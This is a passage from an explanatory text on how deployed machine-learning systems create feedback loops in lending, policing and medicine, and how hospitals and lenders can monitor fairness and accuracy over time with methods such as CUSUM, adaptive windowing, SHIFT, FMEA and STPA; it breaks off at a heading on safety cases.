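The power cut and the new diagnosis codes came from outside the systems they disrupted, but a system can also change its own surroundings. For example, a bank's model decides who gets a loan, the loans change the borrowers' finances, and the model later scores the same people again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs alter the data or behaviour it later encounters. In a reinforcing loop, a small difference leads to decisions that make it larger, while a balancing loop counteracts change. Tests on stored data miss both kinds because the model's decisions don't change the stored cases.

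### One round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether lending rules that are meant to be fair leave a disadvantaged group better off. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

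On average, a loan leaves a borrower's score unchanged when their chance of repaying is two thirds. A loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying raises their score by an average of 52.5 points, while a loan to someone with a 30% chance lowers it by an average of 82.5.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only from borrowers who are more than 80% likely to repay. A bank that cares only about profit therefore lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise, but it turns away people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, who would gain from a loan on average. A fairness rule that gets the bank to lend to them helps their group, but a rule that pushes lending much further can hurt it.

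For example, suppose a bank is considering loans to a group of 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 30 have a 30% chance and the rest have a lower chance. The bank earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default.

| Share of the group approved | Average change in the group's scores | Bank's profit from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 points | +10 |
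| 40% | +12 points | 0 |
| 70% | −12.8 points | −75 |

A bank might still approve 70% of this group if it had to approve both groups at the same rate. If the other group is much larger and most of its members are good customers, refusing them would cost the bank more than making bad loans in the small group.

Liu and colleagues found this effect when they applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in a population that was 82% white and 18% Black. Equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what the loan earned. Equal sensitivity, meaning that the bank approves the same share of
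those who would repay in each group, never lowered the average in this data, and neither did pure profit-seeking. But they proved that equal sensitivity can lower it in other populations. It can even lead a bank to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone.

These results depend on the assumed 75 and 150 points. They also assume that a refusal doesn't affect a person's score and that the bank knows how likely people are to repay. If the bank underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay, it starts out lending that group too little, so fairness rules do harm in fewer situations.

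### Many rounds of lending

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google ran a similar model for many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). One of them, Srinivasan, describes two results in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020).

A lender that equalised sensitivity between groups in every round widened the gap in their credit scores more than a profit-seeking lender did, because it sometimes lent to people in the disadvantaged group who were unlikely to repay. Liu and colleagues had already shown that such overlending can do harm in a single round, although it did not lower the Black group's average score in their test. But the disadvantaged group also received many more loans, so whether the rule helped depends on whether one measures credit scores or access to credit.

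Second, equal sensitivity in every round does not guarantee equal sensitivity overall, so an auditor who checks each round separately can miss a gap between groups. Suppose that in the first year a bank approves 50% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in the second year it approves 90%. Group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank approves 320 of group A's 400, or 80%, but only 240 of group B's 400, or 60%.

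D'Amour and colleagues had to assume values that nobody knows exactly, such as how far a default lowers a borrower's score. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tries many values and estimates which of them matter. For lending, the researchers ran repeated simulations of 768 combinations of settings. Repaying added between 8 and 20 points to a score, and defaulting took away between 16 and 40. A loan with a 45% chance of repayment could therefore raise a borrower's score on average in one simulation, while a loan with an 80% chance could lower it in another.

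The choice of lending rule mattered far more than these values. It explained about 77% of the variation in how much the gap in approval rates grew, while the penalty for default explained about 1%. The gap grew less under profit-seeking than under equal sensitivity. This seems to support D'Amour and colleagues, although She and colleagues measured how much the gap grew from its starting point rather than how wide it was, so a profit-seeking bank that starts with a wide gap and keeps it would score well.

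### People who stop applying

In those simulations, people keep applying however the bank treats them. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using American census data in which the men start out wealthier. A borrower who repays gains wealth, and a group applies more often when it is wealthier or has recently had loans approved. The lender is a learning program that adjusts its decisions to earn more, sometimes with a fairness goal as well. The table shows the results for lenders that accounted for their own effect on the population.

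| Lender's goal | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit and equal sensitivity | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |

The lender with the equal-sensitivity goal met it early and then behaved much like the profit-seeking one. Men applied about four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. Sensitivity stayed equal because it is measured only among people who apply.

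Lenders that ignored their effect on the population mostly ended up approving nearly every applicant, but the wealth gap still reached about 3,100 because men applied much more. Lenders that targeted wealth succeeded only when their goal was to close the gap itself. Those that tried to raise the poorer group's wealth overshot, and women gained about ten times as much as men.

Palit and colleagues found profit-seeking about as harmful as equal sensitivity, whereas both D'Amour and colleagues and She and colleagues had found profit-seeking less harmful. A likely reason is that a default doesn't harm the borrower in Palit and colleagues' model. Lending to people who are unlikely to repay therefore can't make them poorer, and the main way to harm a group is to lend to it too little. In Liu and colleagues' model, by contrast, a bank can harm a group by lending too much but never by refusing. Applying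 these findings to a real bank requires knowing how defaults and refusals affect its customers.

People can also adapt in other ways that change the outcome. Being accepted may help them become better qualified, but it may also give them less reason to try. VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports that researchers modelled both effects and found that a fairness rule helps only when the first effect is stronger. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who leave after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how the lender treats their peers.

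In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) worked out when a fairer policy can also be better for the bank. A loan at the bank's break-even point earns nothing on average, but if it tends to improve the borrower's score, the bank may profit when that person applies again. In Liu and colleagues' example, a borrower at the bank's 80% break-even point gains 30 points on average. Under these conditions, a bank that gives fairness very little weight could give it more and leave both sides better off.

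Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender that judges itself by accuracy can appear to improve because its applicants have become less likely to repay and are therefore easier to refuse correctly.

Feedback loops can even create a gap between groups that start out identical. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) modelled two such groups competing for college places, where attending college makes the next generation more likely to qualify. Chance gives one group a lead, which fades over the generations if the rules treat both groups alike. If the leading group also gets a slight extra advantage, for example through better contacts, the gap becomes permanent.

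### Predictive policing

Predictive policing systems use records of past crimes to decide where to send officers. Officers record more crime in the places they patrol, and those records influence where the system sends them next. She and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this loop. Lum and Isaac (2016) used police data from Oakland, California, to show how a prediction model could lead to over-policing in minority neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically that such a system can end up sending police only to the neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents.

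Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a week. Police record 80% of the crimes in the district they patrol and 20% in the other. District A starts with one more record than district B by chance, so the system sends the patrols there. After ten weeks, A has about 800 new records and B has about 200, although each had 1,000 crimes. The system looks accurate because A produces more records every week. Only a source that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims, could reveal the mistake.

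If the police knew that they recorded 80% of crimes in one district and 20% in the other, they could divide each district's count by its rate to get the actual number of crimes. In practice they would have to estimate these rates. Under Ensign and colleagues' model, another possible remedy is to send some officers to places that the system does not select.

In simulations of predictive policing across 105 combinations of settings, a measure of uneven policing between districts rose from an average of 0.7% to 21.5%. The share of crimes that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation, more than any other setting, and policing was less uneven when that share was higher. However, police discovered fewer crimes overall under the settings with the most even policing.

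### Why most of the evidence is simulated

Most evidence on long-run fairness comes from simulations. Some begin with real data, such as credit scores or police records, but researchers still have to assume how people respond to each decision. Palit and colleagues explain why real responses are hard to study. A bank's past records come from a single lending rule, so they don't show how applicants would have responded to another. A live experiment would mean using rules that researchers expect to harm a protected group, which would be unethical and could break fair-lending rules.

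She and colleagues say they know of no real-world data that could confirm their results. Instead, they compared their lending and policing results with those of earlier models and found that the two agreed. This agreement is weak support because they took many of their assumptions from the same line of research.

Most of the field evidence addresses other questions. The ten-year study of veterans' surgery used real patients' records, but its models did not affect anyone's care, so no feedback loop could form. Liu and colleagues note that social scientists have studied the lasting effects of affirmative action in medical schools and companies. However, people made those selection decisions, not models. The simulations show that a fairness rule can backfire and identify conditions that make this more likely, but they do not estimate how often it happens.

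### Models that prevent what they predict

A medical model can create a feedback loop when doctors successfully act on its predictions. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. For example, when a model warns of an infection and doctors prevent it, the hospital's records show a false alarm.

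Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would fall ill, along with 18 of the other 900. If doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent three quarters of the illnesses, the records look like this:

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
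| Measured sensitivity | 69% | 36% |

The model has helped prevent 30 illnesses, but it appears to have become much worse. Its calibration also looks poor, because it predicted a 40% risk for the flagged patients and only 10% fell ill.

Retraining or recalibrating on these records would make things worse, because the new model would put the risk for patients like these at 10%. If the hospital flags only patients above 20%, it would stop flagging them, doctors would stop giving them the early treatment, and 40 in 100 would once again fall ill. The next retraining would restore the flags, and the cycle could repeat.

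The same process can create a fairness gap. If staff respond to flags for group A but often miss those for group B, the records will show low risk for A and high risk for B. A retrained model that can tell the groups apart may then stop flagging patients in group A, who still need treatment.

To avoid this, a hospital can record which patients received treatment and have the model estimate their risk without treatment. This is difficult if doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, because few similar patients go untreated. Withholding treatment at random would provide the missing data, but it is hard to justify once doctors know that the treatment works. A hospital can measure the model's accuracy more cleanly before launch by running it without showing anyone its predictions. That measurement will become outdated if patients or treatments change.

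### Loss of skill among users

People who use a system may also change by coming to rely on it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients with the tool and 46.6% without it, according to *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* acknowledges that more recent studies of everyday use have cast doubt on the benefit.

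In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined what happens when doctors who have become used to the AI tool work without it. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland and compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the main results.

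| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were similar in both periods, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

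But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or centres to start using the tool, so it can't establish that the AI caused the drop. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment did not capture, and detection may vary with the season or have been falling already. Comparing these centres with similar ones that did not adopt AI over the same months would help rule out some of these explanations. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss, and three months is too short to tell whether the drop would last.

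If the effect is real, it also makes the benefit of AI harder to measure. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before the tool arrived, and now find them in 32% with it and 22% without it. A trial comparing detection with and without the tool today would find a gain of 10 percentage points, but detection has risen only 4 points since before the tool arrived. The other 6 points come from doctors doing worse without the tool than they did before they had it.

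Loss of skill matters most when the AI tool fails or a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have one. A hospital may have approved the tool on the assumption, perhaps correct at the time, that doctors could manage without it. The doctors' own skill was a safeguard, and using the tool as intended may have weakened it.

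## How can erosion be detected in time?

Budzyń and colleagues found the drop in adenoma detection by reviewing old records. To notice a change like that while it is happening, a hospital has to decide in advance what to measure and how big a change should make someone investigate. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9% came with a plan for monitoring them after deployment.

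### What to watch

| What to watch | What it can reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions made at approval | A condition for safety or fairness no longer holds | Often before any harm |
| Inputs | New kinds of case, or missing or altered data | Minutes to days |
| Outputs | The system acts more often, or on different people | Minutes to days |
| Complaints and near misses | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Hours to weeks, if people report them |
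| Outcomes by group | More errors, and who suffers from them | Days to years |

Leveson's leading indicators, which engineers derive from such assumptions, belong in the first row. For Waymo's confirmation requests, a useful indicator would have been how long remote workers would need to answer one request from every car in the city. At 20 answers a minute, that is 10 minutes for 200 cars and 40 minutes for 800. That time increases as the fleet grows, even if the traffic lights never fail.

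Some assumptions fail on a date known in advance, as when American hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes. Davis and colleagues, who studied the two models at Vanderbilt, suggest assigning a team to track changes in clinical guidelines, software, data standards and health policy.

Inputs and outputs are available almost at once, but they can be hard to interpret. Within days, a count of sepsis alerts would have shown the 43% rise in the spring of 2020, but not its cause.

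Davis and colleagues point out that users may notice a failing tool before any statistical monitor detects the problem. Nurses complained about the sepsis alerts in Michigan, and a school district counted Waymo's violations in Austin. But complaints depend on who is able and willing to make them, so harm to a group of patients that rarely complains may go unnoticed.

Outcomes by group are the most direct evidence on fairness. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend choosing a measure that suits the decision. For a sepsis alert, they would compare the share of cases missed in each group, because a delay in treatment can be fatal. For a score that doctors use when talking to families about end-of-life care, they would compare calibration across groups, because the score itself influences the conversation.

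Even outcomes can be ambiguous. In the last year of the Vanderbilt study, patients may have begun returning to hospital less often than the readmission model predicted. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean either that the model was getting worse or that the hospital was getting better.

### CUSUM

A small change is easy to miss if staff judge each month's figures separately. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting small changes that persist. It keeps a running total:

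S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k).

Here x(t) is the latest measurement, m is its expected value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total, S, starts at zero and never goes below it, so a run of good months can't offset later bad ones. When S rises above a limit h, the detector raises an alarm. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the change one wants to detect.

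Suppose a large screening programme confirms 100 true cases a month in one group. The model normally misses 18% of them, and the programme wants to detect a rise to 23%. It therefore sets m at 18 and k at 2.5, and chooses a limit of 12. In month 4 the true miss rate rises to 23%.

| Month | Cases missed, x | x − m − k | Total, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 16 | −4.5 | 0 |
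| 4 | 24 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 21 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 25 | +4.5 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 23 | +2.5 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 24 | +3.5 | 14.5 |

The alarm comes in month 8, although no single month looks extreme. With 100 cases a month, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 3.8 from chance alone, so an alarm set at three standard deviations above the normal monthly count would require at least 30 misses in one month.

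*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares CUSUM with the single-measurement rule. For a change of one standard deviation, a common version of CUSUM takes about 10 measurements on average to raise an alarm, while the single-measurement rule takes about 44. For a change of three standard deviations, the single-measurement rule is slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

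### False alarms and delay

A detector's false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Engineers often express it as the average time between false alarms. The detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm. Raising the limit h makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of measurements between false alarms:

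[exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / 2k²,

with k and h in standard deviations. Replacing k by k minus the size of the change gives the delay. For the screening programme, the results are roughly as follows.

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 2.7 months |
| 8 | 6 years | 3.8 months |
| 12 | 25 years | 5.4 months |

The model misses five extra cases in each month of delay, so a limit of 12 instead of 5 means about 14 more missed cases before the programme detects a real change. If a false alarm takes only a few days of an analyst's time, the lower limit is probably better.

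These figures are based on the assumption that monthly results are independent of each other. In real data they are often correlated, for example because of the seasons or because the same patients return. In one of Bourazas's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between successive measurements cut the average time between false alarms from 200 measurements to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each measurement from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

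This form of CUSUM also detects only increases. To detect a reversal like the one in Amsterdam's welfare model, a city would need to record which group did worse and keep a second running total for changes in the other direction.

An alarm soon after deployment can mean the system never met its standard. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports CUSUM tests on 21 combinations of model and dataset, with 0.1 as the largest acceptable fairness gap. Nine set off an alarm within two steps of deployment, because an earlier correction had not brought the gap below 0.1. Five did so seven or eight steps into a simulated deterioration, and seven never did. In one of those seven, the gap grew from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not exceed 0.1 by enough, or for long enough, to set off an alarm.

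### Adaptive windowing

CUSUM needs an expected value to compare new results with. Adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, compares older data with newer data instead:

1. The detector keeps a list of recent results, such as whether the model caught each true case, and adds new results as they arrive.
2. It splits the list into an older and a newer part at many different points, and compares the averages of the two parts each time.
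3. If a difference is too large to be a plausible result of chance, it raises an alarm and deletes the older part.
4. Otherwise it keeps the whole list. As the list grows, the detector can pick up smaller differences.

Suppose the list holds 1,000 true cases, and the model missed 18% of the oldest 600 and 28% of the newest 400. Chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 5,000 such comparisons, so the detector raises an alarm and deletes the oldest 600 cases.

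From then on, the detector's baseline is 28%. This helps if the change was harmless, but if staff ignore the alarm, the detector won't warn them again while the rate stays at 28%. CUSUM with the original expected value would stay above its limit. Adaptive windowing can therefore make it easier for staff to get used to a worse system, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged booster seals.

Either method finds changes only in what it measures. The detector in the veterans' hospital study tracked calibration across all patients, so it could miss a decline in one group. Software can also monitor fairness. The tool *FairMon* (2026), for example, calculates true and false positive rates for each group as data arrive and plots them over time.

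### How many cases it takes

Monitoring each group separately requires enough true cases from each one. Suppose a model's sensitivity for one group was 82% at approval, and an auditor wants to detect a fall to 77%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of true cases:

N = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

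Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 gives a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The calculation is

[(1.96 × 0.384 + 0.84 × 0.421) / 0.05]² ≈ 22.1² ≈ 490.

If 1% of the group are true cases, the auditor needs outcomes for about 49,000 members to find 490 of them. NIST recommends a small correction that raises the 490 to about 510.

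A hospital that sees 5,000 members of the group a year would need almost ten years. In one year it would find about 50 true cases, and with that many it could reliably detect only a fall to about 66%. At that level, the model would be missing nearly twice as many of the group's cases as before.

The formula gives 490 only by assuming that the original 82% is exact. If the auditor estimated it from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 1,020 true cases. Detecting a five-point change in the gap between two groups is harder still, because it requires four estimates, two for each group (before and after the change). Each estimate would need about 2,000 true cases.

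Hospitals can reduce the number of true cases they need from 490 to about 390 by testing only for a fall in sensitivity, but they then can't detect an improvement. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations monitor their models together. This gives them more cases but can hide a local problem. If sensitivity falls by 20 percentage points at one of ten equally large hospitals, the combined figure falls by only two.

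Staff can also investigate individual errors. If a model has a sensitivity of 82%, it misses about nine of 50 true cases, so staff can look into each one. Nine misses are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably, but they may share a cause, such as a missing test result.

Auditors should at least report the smallest gap they could reliably detect. In Roy and colleagues' simulated data, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. But the audit could reliably detect only age gaps of about 33 points or more, so its results did not show that the model worked equally well for all ages.

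### A fairness monitor on simulated patients

Roy and colleagues also tested CUSUM on a fairness gap. They compared simulated patients who had commercial insurance with those who had no insurance or were on Medicaid, the American public scheme for people with low incomes. For each batch of 1,200 patients, they calculated the gaps between the two groups in sensitivity and false positive rate, and used the larger one. From the 20th batch onwards, they made the model miss more true cases in the disadvantaged group. They ran the test 48 times, using three random seeds for each of 16 diseases.

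| Alarm limit | Changes detected | Average delay, if detected | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 of 48 | 1,800 patients | 12,000 patients |
| Medium | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | 25,000 patients |
| High | 38 of 48 | 3,400 patients | 62,000 patients |

The delays make the detector look better than it is, because they exclude the changes it missed. Seven changes, all from the same random seed, went undetected at every limit. At the medium limit, all 27 false alarms came from another seed.

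One reason is that the detector based its limit on how much the gap varied in the first eight batches. In the seed with the missed changes, the gap varied a lot in those batches, so the limit was high. A hospital that copies another's settings could therefore get many more false alarms or missed changes than it expects. Three seeds are too few to show how often this would happen, and real changes may be smaller or more gradual than the simulated one. Roy and colleagues call their work "an initial probe" and do not recommend a limit.

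### Finding the group that declined

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitors of medical AI should state their error rates in advance. They would test separately whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse. The test of performance asks whether

M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where M₀ is performance before deployment, M₁ is performance now and τ is the largest fall that the hospital will tolerate. Without a tolerance, a monitor with a lot of data would raise alarms about falls too small to matter.

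However, a test that allows for this tolerance needs more cases. Suppose that sensitivity has fallen from 82% to 77% and the hospital tolerates a fall of three points. By NIST's formula for a one-sided test, the hospital needs about 2,600 true cases to show that the fall exceeds the tolerance, compared with 390 to show any fall.

Dolin and colleagues list finding the worst-affected patients as an open problem. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a two-stage method called SHIFT. The user first chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance, partly to avoid tiring staff with trivial alarms.

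1. **Where did performance fall?** SHIFT uses part of the data to search for a subgroup in which accuracy fell by more than the tolerance. It then tests this subgroup on the rest of the data, because a group chosen for its bad results will tend to look bad in the data that led to its selection. It runs one test for a change in the mix of cases and another for a change in the link between inputs and outcomes.
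2. **Why did it fall?** If it finds such a subgroup, SHIFT tests whether a change in one or a few inputs could account for the decline.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a readmission model that they trained at an academic hospital and moved to a hospital serving many poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of patients. SHIFT pointed to the number of emergency department visits as the main explanation. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference, the test no longer detected a significant decline due to the mix of cases.

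In a second example, they moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, but made predictions worse for some people. Updating it only for the subgroup and inputs that SHIFT identified raised the AUC to 0.75, though the margins of error overlap.

SHIFT can miss real declines. In one set of simulations, with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a planted change in the link between inputs and outcomes only 56% of the time. The two older methods it was compared with detected the change 26% and 6% of the time. SHIFT also needs outcome data from both settings, and the subgroup it finds may be unrelated to race, sex or age.

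### Input changes that do no harm

Many changes in a model's inputs do not make its predictions worse. A hospital that raises an alarm at every such change may retrain models for no reason, and its staff may start ignoring the alarms. A hospital can also miss a real decline, because a model can get worse while its inputs look the same. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) simulated both kinds of change in about 590,000 card transactions. A monitor of inputs, model scores and similar signals detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the link between transactions and fraud. Criminals can exploit this gap by making fraudulent payments look like ordinary ones.

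Input monitoring is still useful for prompting a closer look. Fernández-Narro and colleagues propose it as an early indicator because it can start before outcomes are known. But their study of Boston admissions analysed all 12 years together after the fact, so it does not show how much warning a hospital would have had.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". Customers may take weeks to report a fraudulent payment, and some medical outcomes take years to appear. If an outcome takes six months to appear, even a perfect error detector will be at least six months late.

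One way to detect erosion early is to estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If a model flags 100 patients and gives each a 40% risk, the estimate is 40 true cases. This works while the model is well calibrated, but Solozobov points out that it becomes unreliable just when a hospital needs it. If the link between inputs and illness changes so that only 20 of the 100 are ill, the estimate will still be 40.

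Hospitals can also use an earlier outcome as a substitute, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that substitutes can be inaccurate and get worse over time, so staff have to keep checking them against the real outcome. A substitute can hide unfairness if one group rarely gets the test it relies on, as with undiagnosed postpartum depression.

A third option is to pay experts to check a sample of recent cases, concentrating on those where the model is least certain. This gives faster and better evidence when the model makes a diagnosis that a doctor can confirm today, but experts can't yet check a prediction of who will die within five years.

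### Missing group data

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that medical records often leave out or miscode the groups that an auditor wants to compare. An organisation can ask people for this information, but some will refuse, and those who answer may differ from the rest. The organisation also has to protect the data it collects.

Auditors can guess people's group membership from names or addresses instead of asking them, but wrong guesses can hide a gap between groups. Suppose sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and the groups have equal numbers of true cases. If the guesses are wrong for a random fifth of each group, the auditor will measure 76% and 64%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12. If wrong guesses are more common among people for whom the model works badly, the measured gap could be too small or too large.

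Without group labels, SHIFT can find patients for whom a model got worse, but nobody can tell whether those patients are mostly from one protected group.

### Too many tests

Checking more groups and measures raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A hospital that checks five measures for ten groups every month runs 600 tests a year and can expect about 30 false alarms even if nothing changes.

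Making each test stricter could limit false alarms. Dividing the 5% among 20 tests gives each a 0.25% chance of a false alarm and keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. But detecting the fall from 82% to 77% would then take about 920 true cases instead of 490, which makes it even harder to protect small groups. Testing only the few measures that matter most for the decision needs less data, but it means relying on users and complaints to find other problems.

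Dolin and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. A hospital might accept one in ten alarms being false to find more real declines. The right share depends on how much work it takes to reassess a system after each alarm.

If an auditor repeats an ordinary 5% test on the same measure as each new case arrives, the chance of at least one false alarm rises well above 5%. Solozobov describes statistical methods that remain valid however often the auditor checks and whenever they stop. These methods generally need more data than a single test at a fixed time, but they let a hospital act as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

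## How do engineers reassess a system after a change?

When a monitor raises an alarm, or someone plans a change, engineers have to decide which of the system's original tests to repeat. Repeating them all is slow, but the old results may no longer be valid.

Suppose Elm Hospital uses a model that estimates each ward patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next 12 hours. When the risk exceeds 20%, a nurse gets an alert, examines the patient and calls a doctor if necessary. Oak Hospital now wants to use the same model. Oak's patients are older than Elm's, its laboratory takes longer to return blood results, and each nurse looks after 12 patients at night, compared with six at Elm.

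### Change impact analysis

In a change impact analysis, engineers list what has changed, trace which assumptions and tests depended on it, and repeat only those tests. The list should cover more than software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, lists recalibrated sensors, new users and updates to a cloud service as changes. It also lists newly discovered hazards, where only people's knowledge has changed.

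*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a method that marks each part of the original safety argument for reuse, rechecking or revision. Oak's engineers might mark Elm's claims like this:

| Claim accepted at Elm | What differs at Oak | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The software calculates the risk correctly from its inputs | Nothing | Reuse |
| Blood results reach the model within an hour | The laboratory takes up to two hours | Revise |
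| The model detects at least 80% of cases in both men and women | Older patients and slower blood results | Recheck |
| A nurse responds to each alert within 30 minutes | Fewer nurses at night | Recheck |

Only the claim about blood results is directly false at Oak, where the laboratory is slower. But Elm measured the model's sensitivity with fresher results, so Oak has to recheck the sensitivity figure too.

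Engineers can trace only the links that someone has recorded. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) notes that developers traditionally trace these links by hand. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that tracing was still mostly manual and that some developers kept no record of the links at all. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes labelling each piece of evidence and expressing it as a number or a logical formula, so that a search can show which evidence a change has made invalid. This speeds up tracing, but it can't find a dependency that nobody wrote down, such as the Ariane 5 trajectory that the partners left out of the specification.

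### FMEA and STPA

Engineers can repeat the hazard analysis to look for dependencies that nobody recorded. One long-established method is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used for the space shuttle and American nuclear plants, according to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022). A team lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and the ways each could fail. It usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. If a crashed server scores 9, 2 and 1, for a total of 18, and a mislabelled blood sample scores 8, 3 and 8, for a total of 192, the team deals with mislabelling first.

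System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed from her work on system safety, starts from the harm instead. At Oak, it might go like this:

1. **Losses.** The team lists what it wants to prevent, such as a patient dying because treatment came too late, or women getting worse care than men. It then names the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a patient with sepsis going untreated for hours.
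2. **Control structure.** The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each action, and what information comes back. The model alerts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor, and the doctor orders treatment. Blood results go back to the model.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the team asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to do it, to do it at the wrong time, or to do too much or too little of it. For example, a nurse's call to the doctor is unsafe if it comes hours after the patient starts to get worse.
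4. **Scenarios.** The team asks how this could happen. The model might calculate a low risk from blood taken two hours earlier, and a nurse with 11 other patients might then put off examining this one.

No part has failed. The laboratory is meeting its two-hour target, the model is calculating correctly from the data it has, and the nurse is responding to alerts as instructed. An FMEA of Oak's equipment could look the same as Elm's, because the two hospitals have the same parts, which can fail in the same ways. The STPA diagram shows which links are changed by the slower results and busier nurses, so the team knows which actions to reconsider.

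A careful FMEA team could find the same problem if it included the nurse's response as a step. FMEA's scores also help a team decide what to fix first, whereas STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is.

### The safety case

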